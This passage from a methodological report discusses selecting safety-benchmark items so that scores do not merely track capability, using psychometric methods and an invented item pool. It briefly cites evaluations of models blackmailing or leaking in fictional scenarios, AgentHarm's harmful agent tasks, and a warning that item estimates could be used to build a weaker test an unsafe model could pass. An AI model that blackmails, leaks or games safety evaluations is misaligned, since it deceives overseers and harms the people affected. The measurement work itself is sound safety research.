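Six items out of 5,694 is a remarkable result, but some results in the table don't fit the theory. Adaptive selection should help most when discriminations vary a lot, yet it clearly beat random selection on SimpleSafetyTests, where they vary least. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556. This may be because only 19 models were available to estimate 11,435 discriminations, and such estimates are unstable with so few models.

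On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models differ too little on this benchmark for selection to matter. This seems doubtful, because Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench was the only one of four refusal datasets with enough variation left for an item-level analysis. Large differences between models could also explain the result, since almost any 17 items would then rank them.

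Static tests did nearly as well as adaptive ones if the selection took account of the items already chosen. One method repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the models' standard errors. At the sizes in the table, its agreement was never more than 0.05 below the adaptive figure. A simpler method ranks each item by its own total information. On Anthropic Red Team, its agreement was only 0.68 with 51 items, lower than for random selection, probably because it selects many items that are informative about the same few models. Ranking items one at a time by capability loading also ignores what the other kept items contribute.

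Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly studied how accurately a short test predicts the full score. They built three static tests of 25 items, one for each of the three abilities they had identified across eight benchmarks. Together, the 75 items are less than 2% of the suite. The table gives the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) and the rank correlation for models that were not used to choose the items.

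| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Adaptive selection helps mainly when the test is very short. About ten adaptive items were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and their prediction error was 18% to 34% lower than that of ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50, random selection predicted the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

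### Why a short test can inherit the link with capability

Both studies chose items to reproduce the full benchmark, not for low capability loading. If the full score tracks capability, a subset that reproduces it well should too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make a related point about averages of benchmarks that pull in opposite directions, which are incoherent scores and remain so when they are estimated more efficiently.

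In the invented pool, keeping the most informative half of the items raises the score's correlation with capability from 0.62 to 0.68. If pass rates are similar, ranking items by information is nearly the same as ranking them by their correlation with the rest of the benchmark, which puts the capability-heavy items first. The most informative half contains the 20 capability-heavy items, the ten safety-heavy items and 20 mixed items. Its reliability is 0.90, the same as the full pool's, and it correlates with the full score at 0.96. The half with the lowest capability loadings correlates with the full score at only 0.86, so someone choosing by rank agreement would prefer the most informative half.

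Rank agreement of 0.90 doesn't pin down the capability correlation, though. If a subset correlates with the full score at r, and the full score correlates with capability at c, then the subset's own capability correlation must lie between

rc − √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) and rc + √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)).

With r = 0.90 and c = 0.62, that range runs from 0.22 to 0.90. If the differences between the short and full scores are unrelated to capability, the expected correlation is 0.56, the middle of the range. Even at r = 0.99, the range is still 0.50 to 0.72. Anyone who shortens a benchmark therefore has to remeasure its correlation with capability, even if the short version ranks models almost exactly as the full one does.

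### The nearest thing to a test of the rule

No published study seems to rank safety items by capability loading, keep the fraction with the lowest loadings, and report the effect on the total score. In their agent audit, Wang and colleagues statistically adjusted whole scores for capability without changing the items.

The closest work is from Ai2, which fitted a statistical model with several ability dimensions to more than 34,000 items, without labels for which benchmarks were about safety. The two main dimensions that emerged matched safety and general reasoning. The fitted model estimates how well each item separates AI models on each dimension. A benchmark builder could use these estimates to find items that separate models well on safety but poorly on reasoning.

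Ai2 used the estimates to keep the items that best distinguished stronger from weaker models, while preserving a mix of difficulties. Keeping 10% of the items gave nearly the same measures of the models' safety and reasoning as the full set, and keeping 50% often came even closer. The researchers don't report selecting items for a weak relation to reasoning. All the models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, so a benchmark builder would have to repeat the estimates on current models.

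They also warn that someone could use such estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, producing a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. A builder who selects items only for low capability loading can accidentally remove some of the same questions.

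## Selecting items to reach a target correlation

An item cutoff or a retained fraction selects items individually, without directly controlling how strongly the total score correlates with capability. A builder can instead set a maximum for that correlation, then look for the set of items that best measures the safety component without exceeding it. Requiring a minimum reliability rules out sets that meet this limit only because they are short or noisy.

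As an optimization problem, the task is to choose items so that the total's correlation with the safety component is as high as possible, while

- the capability correlation lies between −c and c, where c is the target correlation;
- the reliability is at least some fixed value, such as 0.75.

The quantity to maximize involves the safety component, which nobody observes. Under the two-component model, however, the reliable variance of a total has only two parts, one from capability and one from the safety component. It follows that

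correlation with the safety component = √(reliability − capability correlation²).

A builder can estimate both terms on the right side of the formula. A ceiling of 0.30 on the capability correlation and a floor of 0.75 on reliability guarantee a correlation with the safety component of at least √(0.75 − 0.09) = 0.81. If two sets of items have the same capability correlation, the more reliable set is better. However, the formula counts everything the items share apart from capability as part of the safety component, so it would give a high value to a set of twenty near-copies of one prompt. The builder therefore also needs to set a minimum number of items for each topic.

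### When dropping an item lowers the correlation

Dropping an item changes both parts of the fraction that gives the capability correlation. Write C for the numerator, the sum of item SD × capability loading over all items, and S for the SD of the total, so that the correlation is r = C/S. Dropping an item with SD s and capability loading L reduces the numerator to C − sL. If S′ is the SD of the new total, the correlation falls when (C − sL)/S′ is less than C/S. For a positive r, rearranging gives

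L > r × (S − S′)/s.

If the item makes up only a small share of the total, the SD falls by about s times the item-total correlation. The fraction on the right is then just the item-total correlation, and the rule becomes: dropping an item lowers the capability correlation when

capability loading > current capability correlation × item-total correlation.

This table applies the rule to the invented pool, first with all 100 items and then with the 80 left after dropping the capability-heavy ones. Dropping an item helps when its loading is above the threshold.

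| Group | Capability loading | Item-total correlation, full pool | Threshold, full pool | Threshold, 80 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-heavy | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | |
| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Noise-dominated | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Safety-heavy | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

In the full pool, dropping a mixed item slightly raises the total score's correlation with capability. The item correlates with capability less than the total does, so keeping it lowers the total's correlation. Dropping all 50 mixed items would raise the correlation from 0.62 to 0.71. Without the capability-heavy items, the total's correlation is only 0.395, and the same mixed items, still with a loading of 0.15, become the ones to drop. No fixed item cutoff can make both decisions correctly, because whether to drop an item depends on what else is in the benchmark.

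The approximation is unreliable for short tests. In the small table of four items and six models, item D has a loading of 0.68. This is below the approximate threshold of 0.96 × 0.82 = 0.78, so dropping the item should raise the correlation, but doing so lowers it from 0.96 to 0.88. The exact threshold, which uses the actual fall in the SD, is 0.61, below item D's loading. With a computer, there is little reason to use the approximation except as an aid to understanding.

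Psychologists worked out this rule in the 1950s for the opposite purpose, to make a test correlate as highly as possible with an outside criterion such as later grades. Gleser and DuBois (1951), in *A Successive Approximation Method of Maximizing Test Validity*, divided each item's correlation with the criterion by its item-total correlation and kept items whose ratio was high relative to the whole test's correlation with the criterion. They then recomputed the ratios for the selected items and adjusted the set, using an exact cutoff at every cycle. A benchmark builder instead drops the items with high ratios. Green (1951), in *A Note on Item Selection for Maximum Validity*, describes the method as similar to earlier ones by Horst and Gulliksen.

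Webster (1956), in *Maximizing Test Validity by Item Selection*, derived the exact condition for discarding any number of items at once and proved that discarding a single item that meets it always increases the correlation with the criterion. He also discussed why the maximum reached this way isn't unique. Two benchmark builders who start from the same pool but drop items in a different order can therefore finish with different sets, neither of which they can improve by dropping one more item.

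More refined selection rules don't always work better. Myers (1964), in *Item Analysis and Test Reliability*, compared four ways of choosing items from a 32-item multiple-choice test, with an essay test as the outside criterion. One used the item's correlation with the total score, and another used what was in effect Gleser and DuBois's ratio. He analyzed the items on 300 cases and checked the results on three further samples of 100. All four procedures did about equally well.

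That result probably doesn't apply here. A multiple-choice test and an essay test of the same subject should largely reflect the same ability, so an item that is good by one measure tends to be good by the others. In the invented pool, the measures conflict because the capability-heavy items have both the highest item-total correlations, a reason to keep them, and the highest ratios, a reason to drop them.

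### A greedy algorithm

The simplest way to use the deletion rule is a greedy search, which at each step makes the single change with the largest immediate benefit.

1. Fix the ceiling, the reliability floor and the topic quotas, and set some models aside for a final check.
2. Deal with noise-dominated items, and start with everything that remains.
3. Compute the total score's capability correlation and its reliability on the selection models.
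4. If the reliability is below the floor, stop. This route leads to no acceptable set, and the builder needs better items.
5. If the capability correlation is within the ceiling, go to step 7.
6. For each item that the quotas allow to go, compute what the correlation would be without it. Drop the item whose removal lowers it most, and return to step 3.
7. Try putting back each dropped item, and try swapping dropped items for kept ones. Accept any change that raises the estimated correlation with the safety component and respects the limits.

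For a 400-item benchmark, step 6 requires at most about 80,000 correlations, which a laptop computes quickly. The steps assume that the total score starts positively correlated with capability. If the correlation is negative, the search drops the items whose removal brings it closest to zero.

The search on the invented pool starts after the noise-dominated items have been removed, with 80 items, a correlation of 0.63 and a ceiling of 0.30. It drops all 20 capability-heavy items, which lowers the correlation to 0.405, and then 34 of the mixed items. The 10 safety-heavy items and 16 mixed items remain. Keeping one more mixed item would raise the correlation to 0.303, just above the ceiling.

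A search that skips step 2 ends with a different set of items. It keeps all 20 noise-dominated items, because dropping one always raises the measured correlation a little. It also keeps the ten safety-heavy items and 20 mixed ones. These are the same 50 items that the half rule kept.

| | Noise removed first (26 items) | Noise left in (50 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability correlation | 0.297 | 0.296 |
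| Noise-corrected correlation | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with the safety component | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Reliability | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The 26 items are better than the 50 at the same measured correlation and cost about half as much to run. A reliability floor of 0.75 would have rejected the second set. No other selection from this pool correlates more highly with the safety component under the same ceiling. This is partly luck, because the groups are so distinct that a greedy search is unlikely to miss the best selection.

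### When a wider search does better

Greedy searches can get stuck. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on how common practices in building questionnaires harm their validity, criticizes sequential procedures because they can't reconsider an item after removing it, even though every removal changes the statistics behind the earlier choices. Step 7 above helps, but only with changes of one or two items.

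Trying every possible set is out of the question, since there are about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose 26 items from 100. Integer programming, a family of methods for optimizing yes-or-no choices, can find the best set without trying them all, and it works most easily when every condition is a simple sum over the chosen items. A ceiling on the measured correlation isn't of that kind, because the SD of the total depends on every pair of items. A ceiling on the noise-corrected correlation is. If the items have equal SDs, that correlation stays within c as long as

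sum of capability loadings ≤ t × sum of safety loadings, where t = c/√(1 − c²).

For c = 0.30, t is 0.314. Each item then has an excess, its capability loading minus 0.314 times its safety loading, and the excesses of the chosen items must add up to zero or less. In the invented pool each safety-heavy item has an excess of −0.076, so ten of them make room for 0.76. A mixed item uses up 0.071 of that, and there is room for ten. A single capability-heavy item would use 0.44, as much as six mixed ones. (For a two-sided limit, the builder adds the same condition with the signs of the capability loadings reversed.)

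A greedy search can miss the best selection. Suppose the safety-heavy items leave room for an excess of 0.25, and three other items are available. Item X has an excess of 0.25 and a safety loading of 0.45. Items Y and Z each have an excess of 0.15 and a safety loading of 0.25. All three together exceed the limit, so a search that drops the item with the largest excess drops X. Y and Z still exceed the limit, so it drops one of them too and ends with a single item whose safety loading is 0.25. Keeping X alone would have met the limit with a loading of 0.45. With hundreds of similar items and one limit, such losses rarely matter. They can grow when the builder adds topic quotas, a fixed length and pairs of items that mustn't appear together. Integer programming handles all of these constraints because they are also simple sums. Reliability isn't a simple sum, but the builder can solve the problem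 for several lengths and check the reliability of each solution.

Some goals can't be expressed as sums, and for those psychologists have used search methods inspired by nature. Schroeders, Wilhelm and Olaru (2016), in *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction*, shortened an 89-item picture vocabulary test that 14,500 German ninth graders had taken. One of their methods was ant colony optimization, which imitates how ants find short routes by following scent trails. The program draws many random sets of items and scores each set as a whole. Items from good sets become more likely to be drawn in the next round, and after many rounds the draws settle on similar sets. They scored each set by adding up four parts: how well a single factor fitted the answers, reliability, average difficulty, and how far the short test's correlations with outside variables differed from the full test's. A benchmark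 builder could replace the last part with a penalty for capability correlations above the ceiling.

The other methods were a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates good sets of items, and a stepwise procedure, which repeatedly dropped the item with the weakest factor loading. With 15 items left, the stepwise procedure had shifted one of the outside correlations by 0.13, while the largest shift under either of the other two methods was 0.04. The stepwise versions were very reliable, but they kept the easy questions. In the 15-item version, an average of 92% of the students answered each question correctly.

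This is weaker evidence against stepwise searches than it looks, because the two methods differed in their goals as well as in how they searched. The stepwise procedure selected only for high factor loadings, while the ant colony's score explicitly included the outside correlations. Schroeders and colleagues conclude that a selection procedure can do badly on any criterion it doesn't explicitly include. A greedy search that recomputes the capability correlation at every step does include that criterion. Their results also give no reason to prefer the most elaborate method, because the genetic algorithm took ten minutes, the ant colony took over 24 hours, and the short tests were about equally good.

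A reasonable order is to start with the greedy search, move to integer programming if there are several firm limits, and use a random search for goals that are defined only for a whole set of items. Random searches don't guarantee the best solution, so Schroeders and colleagues ran the ant colony algorithm three times from different starting points and kept the best result.

### Where to put the ceiling

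The obvious ceiling for the total score's correlation with capability is 0.40, the convention of Ren and colleagues. Capability accounts for 16% of the variance in total scores at a correlation of 0.40 and 9% at 0.30. In the invented pool without its noise items, a ceiling of 0.40 leaves 57 items, 0.30 leaves 26, and 0.20 leaves 15.

How much a low ceiling weakens the benchmark as a measure of safety depends on how closely real safety, measured independently, follows capability. If the two correlate at 0.3, a total score that is uncorrelated with capability can still correlate with safety at up to √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.95. If they correlate at 0.6, the limit is 0.80. A strict ceiling therefore does little harm when the behavior being measured has little to do with ability, but it distorts the measurement when the behavior improves with ability. A builder who doesn't know which case applies should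 at least not treat zero correlation with capability as the ideal.

The limit should apply to negative correlations as well as positive ones. Desai and colleagues found that privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks have strong negative correlations with capability benchmarks, and a limit on positive values alone would let all of them through. When they tested whether individual benchmarks were mislabeled, they ignored the sign of each correlation because a score that reliably falls as another rises isn't distinct from it.

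It also helps to state the ceiling for the noise-corrected correlation. A limit on the measured correlation becomes easier to meet as a benchmark gets noisier, which is how the 50 items with noise passed, and harder to meet as a benchmark gets longer. If the builder doubled the 26-item set by adding the same mix of items, the measured correlation would rise from 0.297 to 0.317 and the benchmark would fail. The noise-corrected correlation would stay at 0.34.

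Requiring the noise-corrected correlation to stay below 0.30 leaves ten safety-heavy and ten mixed items in the invented pool. The total score on these 20 items has a measured correlation of 0.25 with general capability and a reliability of 0.73, which is below a minimum of 0.75. No selection from this pool meets both conditions comfortably, so the benchmark needs more items like the safety-heavy ones. Five more would allow a 30-item set with a reliability of 0.80.

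### Loadings that cancel

Items that follow capability closely but in opposite directions can cancel out, so the total score doesn't follow it at all. A target correlation therefore has a loophole that a cutoff on absolute loadings doesn't. The benchmark with twenty items at 0.30 and twenty at −0.30, used earlier to compare one-sided and absolute cutoffs, would pass any ceiling on the total's correlation. Selecting items for a low total correlation will produce such combinations even if no one intends it, because each item with a negative loading lets the benchmark keep another with a positive loading.

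The positive and negative loadings balance only for the models used to select the items. Suppose newer models all pass 15 of the 20 items with positive loadings. Those 15 items no longer separate models, so they stop affecting the correlation. That leaves five items with loadings of 0.30 and twenty with loadings of −0.30, and the total score's correlation with capability falls from zero to −0.50 even though the benchmark is unchanged.

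Negative loadings can come from the scoring rule. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport, expanded to 440 with variants. The harm score is mostly a checklist of whether the agent used the right tools, in the right order, with the right details, and an agent that gets partway earns partial credit. This suits the benchmark's purpose of finding out whether an attack on a model leaves it able to do real damage. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that within a model family, more capable models that don't refuse generally get higher harm scores.

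Wang and colleagues subtracted the result from 1 to get a safety score, and they point out that a failed attempt at harm then counts as safe. For example, a weak model that attempts every task and completes a fifth of the checklist on average would score 0.80. A stronger model that refuses half of the tasks and completes 90% of the checklist on the others would score 0.55, so it would look less safe despite refusing more often.

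Whether this makes the loadings negative depends on how refusals change with capability. Wang and colleagues list AgentHarm safety scores and published GPQA scores for 18 models, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.12. Five of the six models with the highest safety scores are below the median on GPQA, including Llama 3.1 8B, which ranks first on safety and second to last on GPQA. But the four models with the lowest safety scores are also below the median, and o3-mini, which has the highest GPQA score, ranks fourth on safety. The near-zero correlation could well result from two opposing effects, with weak models failing at harmful tasks and some strong ones refusing them. AgentHarm records refusals separately, so a builder can split the score into how often a model refuses and how well it performs on the tasks it doesn't refuse.

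Cancellation can be part of a benchmark's design. A benchmark may combine harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, to penalize models that refuse everything. Desai and colleagues compared how well one shared ability and two separate abilities predict models' responses to a pair of benchmarks. Using separate abilities helped most when one benchmark measured refusal and the other over-refusal. Their shared-ability model can't represent an inverse relation, so the gain may partly reflect a single tendency to refuse that raises one score and lowers the other. In either case, a single total hides how a model handles each kind of request, so two scores would be clearer.

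To guard against accidental cancellation, the builder can cap the absolute value of each item's loading as well as the total score's correlation with capability. The builder should also report that correlation separately for the items with positive loadings and the items with negative ones. If both correlations are far from zero, the total score's correlation is low because the two groups cancel each other out.

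### How uncertain the total's correlation is

A ceiling of 0.30 sounds precise, but the correlation it applies to is an estimate from a limited number of models. The usual way to get an interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) for n unrelated models. A correlation of 0.40 gives z = 0.42. With 26 models the standard error is 0.21, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.015 to 0.83, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.01 to 0.68. A benchmark with a measured correlation of 0.40 could therefore be nearly independent of capability or mostly reflect it.

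The last column of the table gives the highest measured correlation that would show, with 95% confidence, that the true value is below 0.40.

| Models | 95% interval around 0.40 | Measured value needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.08 to 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 26 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 77 | 0.19 to 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 192 | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.29 |

To establish that a benchmark measuring 0.30 is truly below 0.40, a builder would need about 210 unrelated models.

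In the audit by Wang and colleagues, for example, the R-Judge score based on harmless records had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across all 20. A builder with only the first nine would have concluded that the score mostly measured capability and rejected it. With all 20, the score would have met a ceiling of 0.30. The formula above, which is only approximate for rank correlations and very small samples, gives intervals of 0.43 to 0.97 for nine models and −0.30 to 0.56 for 20. The first result was therefore less informative than 0.85 suggests, and the second doesn't establish that the true correlation is under 0.30.

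They found something similar with two safety benchmarks. On seven models, the same R-Judge score had a correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm safety, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behavior and refusing harmful tasks. On 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model estimate ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on which developer's models they left out.

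Correlations may also differ between generations of models. For 21 models from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and the avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. For 19 models they added later, the correlation was 0.07. Chance could explain the difference, but a builder still couldn't safely apply the first figure to the newer models.

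### Checking on models not used for selection

Fisher's interval assumes that the builder chose the items without looking at these correlations. Selecting items for a low correlation breaks that assumption, because it tends to keep items whose loadings came out low by chance.

Selecting items by their estimated loadings can make the total score look much less correlated with capability than it is. Suppose 100 items all have the same true loadings, 0.15 on capability and 0.25 on safety. A builder estimates the loadings from 26 models and keeps the 50 items with the lowest estimated capability loadings. On those 26 models, the 50-item total will have a correlation with capability of about zero on average. On new models the correlation will be 0.47, barely below the 0.49 of the full set. If the builder used 192 models instead, the correlation would be about 0.32 on those models and still 0.47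 on new ones.

To test whether the target correlation holds for new models, the builder needs models that played no part in the selection. The builder divides the pool before starting and keeps all models from one developer on the same side, because related models would share some of the chance results that influenced the selection. The builder uses only the selection models to identify noisy items, estimate the loadings, and decide when to stop the search. The builder then computes the total score on the held-out models, correlates it with their capability scores, and reports that correlation with its uncertainty interval. If the result is disappointing and the builder adjusts the items in response, the held-out models have become selection models, and the next check needs new ones.

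Questionnaire developers routinely choose items on one set of people and check the result on another. *Validation of the German Five-Factor Narcissism Inventory* used an ant colony search on samples totaling 1,823 people to choose 30 items, then checked them on other samples totaling 1,098. Benchmark builders have far fewer models. Dividing 77 models in half leaves about 39 for the check, and a held-out correlation of 0.30 then has a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.56. The check avoids the bias of testing items on the models used to select them, but an interval that wide is not very informative.

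With so few models, a builder can leave out one developer's models at a time, repeat the whole selection on the others, and compute the total score for the models left out. Each round may select different items, so this tests the selection procedure more than any particular list. Comparing the rounds also shows which items are selected consistently. An item selected in only half of the rounds is on the list largely by luck. *Development and validation of a short form*, which shortened a test of reasoning with colored patterns, repeated its selection on 100 random splits of the data and counted how often each item in the final form was selected again.

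A further check that takes little work is to correlate the total score with a second capability score, built from benchmarks that the selection didn't use. The selected items may by chance be unrelated to one set of capability tests and still correlate with another. Zimny, Schroeders and Wilhelm (2024), in *Ant colony optimization for parallel test assembly*, ran a similar check on three 12-item knowledge tests that they built from 120 questions. Besides cross-validating the tests, they examined how the scores related to variables that the search hadn't used.

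The other check is to split the models by date, selecting items on older models and testing on newer ones, which comes closest to how people will use the benchmark. Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and their main findings held in both groups. But those findings concern whole benchmarks, which are much steadier than a set of items chosen for its correlation in one pool of models. They released their item-level scores for all 53 models, so a builder could run a new benchmark on some of the same models and take the capability scores from the released data.

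## Weighing lower capability correlation against reliability

Dropping items usually lowers both the total score's correlation with capability and its reliability. How much reliability a builder should give up depends on where that reliability comes from. This table compares the rules on the invented pool of 100 items, using the items' true loadings.

| Version | Items | Capability correlation | Noise-corrected correlation | Reliability | Correlation with the safety component |
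|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 100 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Item cutoff of 0.20 | 80 | 0.395 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Item cutoff of 0.10 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Lowest half | 50 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Ceiling of 0.30 on the total | 26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The full pool is the most reliable version, but only the cutoff of 0.10 produces a total that tracks the safety component less closely.

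The comparison favors the last row, because there the builder removed the noise-dominated items before applying the rule. If the builder removes them before applying every cutoff, the cutoff of 0.20 leaves 60 items and the cutoff of 0.10 leaves ten. Between those two sets, the capability correlation falls from 0.405 to 0.10 and reliability from 0.86 to 0.66, but the correlation with the safety component falls only from 0.84 to 0.81. In the smaller set, capability accounts for less of the variance and random error for more, and these changes nearly offset each other.

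Random error is usually a smaller problem than correlation with capability, because adding items reduces it and it doesn't consistently favor any model. Capability consistently raises the scores of the same models, and it increases from year to year. If next year's models are two SDs more capable and the safety component hasn't changed, their average score will be 0.8 SDs higher on the 60 items and 0.2 SDs higher on the ten. This matters less to someone who only compares models of similar capability, who would do better with the 60 items.

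### Reliability that comes from capability

Every repeatable difference between models counts as signal in a reliability estimate, including differences in capability. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that systematic influences unrelated to what a test is meant to measure, such as verbal skill in a mathematics test, threaten its validity but rarely play any role in estimating its reliability.

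Under the two-component model, the builder can subtract the part that comes from capability:

safety-specific reliability = reliability − capability correlation².

This is the share of the total's variance that comes from the safety component, and it equals the square of the total's correlation with that component. The full pool's reliability of 0.89 consists of 0.39 from capability and 0.50 from the safety component. For the 26 items, the reliability of 0.76 consists of 0.09 and 0.67. Selecting items lowered the total's reliability but raised the part that matters for a safety benchmark. (If the capability score is itself noisy, the builder first divides the squared correlation by that score's reliability, since otherwise the formula gives the safety component too much credit.)

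The audit of agent benchmarks by Wang and colleagues reports enough to do this subtraction approximately for two real scores. For their test of blackmail and leaking, it leaves 0.51 out of a reliability of 0.70. For the R-Judge score based on harmless records, it leaves 0.96 out of 0.99, even though a model can get a perfect score there by labeling every record harmless.

Psychologists have a closely related statistic, hierarchical omega, which comes from the work of Roderick McDonald. It is the share of a total's variance that comes from one factor common to all the items:

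hierarchical omega = (sum of the items' loadings on the common factor)² / variance of the total.

*Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable* (Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes omega hierarchical from ordinary omega, which also counts factors that only some of the items share. Putting the full pool's safety loadings into the formula for omega hierarchical gives 20.5² / 832.6 = 0.50, the same as the safety-specific reliability.

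A builder needs an outside capability score to get this figure, because a factor analysis of the benchmark's items alone can't show which part of the common variance is capability. In the full pool, the first factor from a standard analysis would account for 88% of the total's variance, but it would correlate at 0.73 with capability and at 0.68 with the safety component. Zinbarg and colleagues also reject the first factor as an estimate of hierarchical omega because it did badly in their simulations, but a builder using a better method would still need the outside score.

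If the builder treats capability as the general factor, the relevant statistic is the reliability that remains after removing that factor. *The Intolerance of Uncertainty Inventory*, an article about a questionnaire used in screening for anxiety and depression, reports this statistic, a form of omega, for subscales and notes that it is usually lower than the subscale's ordinary omega.

### The error on one model's score

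Reliability describes a whole pool of models, but people often want to know how far to trust the score of one. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a model's score and the average it would get over many equivalent tests:

standard error = SD of the total × √(1 − reliability).

The table gives this error in standard deviations of the total. The other columns show how often the score would put two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming that capability, the safety component and the errors are all normally distributed. The "stable score" is the total without its random error.

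| Version | Reliability | Standard error | Right order by stable score | Right order by safety component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0.89 | 0.33 | 89% | 75% |
| Ceiling of 0.30 (26 items) | 0.76 | 0.49 | 84% | 81% |
| Cutoff of 0.10 (30 items) | 0.36 | 0.80 | 71% | 70% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right. The full pool is better than the 26 items at reproducing its own ranking but worse at ranking models by the safety component.

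With a reliability of 0.36, a model that is truly average could easily score 0.8 SDs above or below the mean. That is roughly enough to move it from the middle of the pool to the edge of the top or bottom fifth, so individual models' scores mean little.

Lee and Harris note that the standard error depends relatively little on who takes the test. Reliability does depend on who takes it, because it measures the differences between test-takers relative to the error. Suppose someone compares a group of leading models whose stable scores vary half as much as those of the models in the original study. If the error stays the same, reliability drops from 0.89 to 0.68 for the full pool and from 0.76 to 0.44 for the 26 items. A builder who expects people to compare similar models should estimate reliability on similar models.

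### Lengthening the reduced test

The standard way to recover lost reliability is to add items. If a test has reliability r and the builder makes it m times as long with items of the same kind, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives

new reliability = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With m = 2 this is the adjustment for split halves. Solving for m shows how long a test must be to reach a given reliability:

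m = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target)).

Raising the reliability of the 26-item test from 0.76 to 0.90 requires an m of about 2.9, or about 74 items. The correlation with the safety component would rise from 0.82 to 0.89. The capability correlation would also rise, from 0.30 to 0.32, so the more reliable test would exceed a ceiling of 0.30 on the measured correlation.

The builder would need about 19 new items rather than 48. The 74-item test needs about 45 mixed items and 29 safety-heavy ones, and the pool already has 50 mixed items and ten safety-heavy ones. But if only one in ten new drafts turned out to be safety-heavy, as in the original pool, the builder would have to write and test about 190 drafts to get the missing items.

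### Choosing a reliability floor

Widaman and colleagues list the usual conventions for psychological tests. Reliability between 0.70 and 0.80 is acceptable for research, between 0.80 and 0.90 is preferable, and assessing or diagnosing individuals requires more than 0.90. By these conventions, the 26-item test would be reliable enough to study how safety scores relate to training methods, where errors average out over many models, but not to assess a single model.

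A builder can also derive the floor from the decision that the score will serve. Suppose a developer releases a model only if its score is above a threshold. A model whose stable score is d SDs below the threshold should pass by luck at most 5% of the time. The standard error must then be no more than d/1.645, so

minimum reliability = 1 − (d/1.645)².

To keep the chance of passing by luck to at most 5%, the test needs a reliability of 0.91 for models half an SD below the threshold and 0.63 for models a full SD below. A model half an SD below would pass by luck 6% of the time with the full pool, 15% with the 26 items, and 27% with the 30 items left by the cutoff of 0.10. Comparing two models is harder because both scores contain error. If their stable scores are one SD apart, the test needs a reliability of 0.82 to keep the chance that the worse model scores higher to at most 5%.

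Requiring a minimum ordinary reliability can lead to the wrong choice if the decision is about safety. The full pool comes closest to a reliability of 0.91, but a model that is one SD more capable than another, with the same safety component, will on average score 0.62 SDs higher on it. That difference alone could put the more capable model over the threshold, and retesting would not reveal the mistake.

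A second floor, on safety-specific reliability, guards against this. A floor of 0.64 ensures a correlation of at least 0.80 with the safety component, enough to order about four in five pairs of models correctly. Among the five versions, only the cutoff of 0.20 and the ceiling of 0.30 meet this floor.

### What the dropped items covered

So far, the comparison has treated capability as contamination. But where safe behavior requires capability, dropping items narrows what the benchmark measures. Widaman and colleagues warn that most common ways of shortening a questionnaire can narrow its content, and say researchers should then describe the short form as a measure of a narrower construct. They also describe a paradox Jane Loevinger pointed out in 1954. Making items more alike increases both reliability and validity up to a point, after which reliability keeps rising while validity falls.

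The next table gives the correlation between real safety and three versions of the invented benchmark, to show what is lost in the narrowing. The calculation assumes that the safety component matches the part of real safety that is unrelated to capability.

| Correlation of real safety with capability | Full pool | 60 items (noise removed, cutoff of 0.20) | 26 items (ceiling of 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
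| 0 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

If real safety is unrelated to capability, both reduced versions are clearly better measures than the full pool. If the two correlate at 0.6, the full pool is the best measure, and the strict ceiling makes the benchmark substantially worse. The 60-item version does well in all three cases, so it is the safer choice for a builder who doesn't know which case applies.

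Ren and colleagues would resist restoring the capability-heavy items even in the last case. They define AI safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general capability progress, so they give low priority to problems that bigger models will solve anyway. They also argue that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer overall, because the same progress that makes it more truthful also makes it more useful for building weapons. A benchmark that rewards capability would include the gain in truthfulness in its score without accounting for the added danger.

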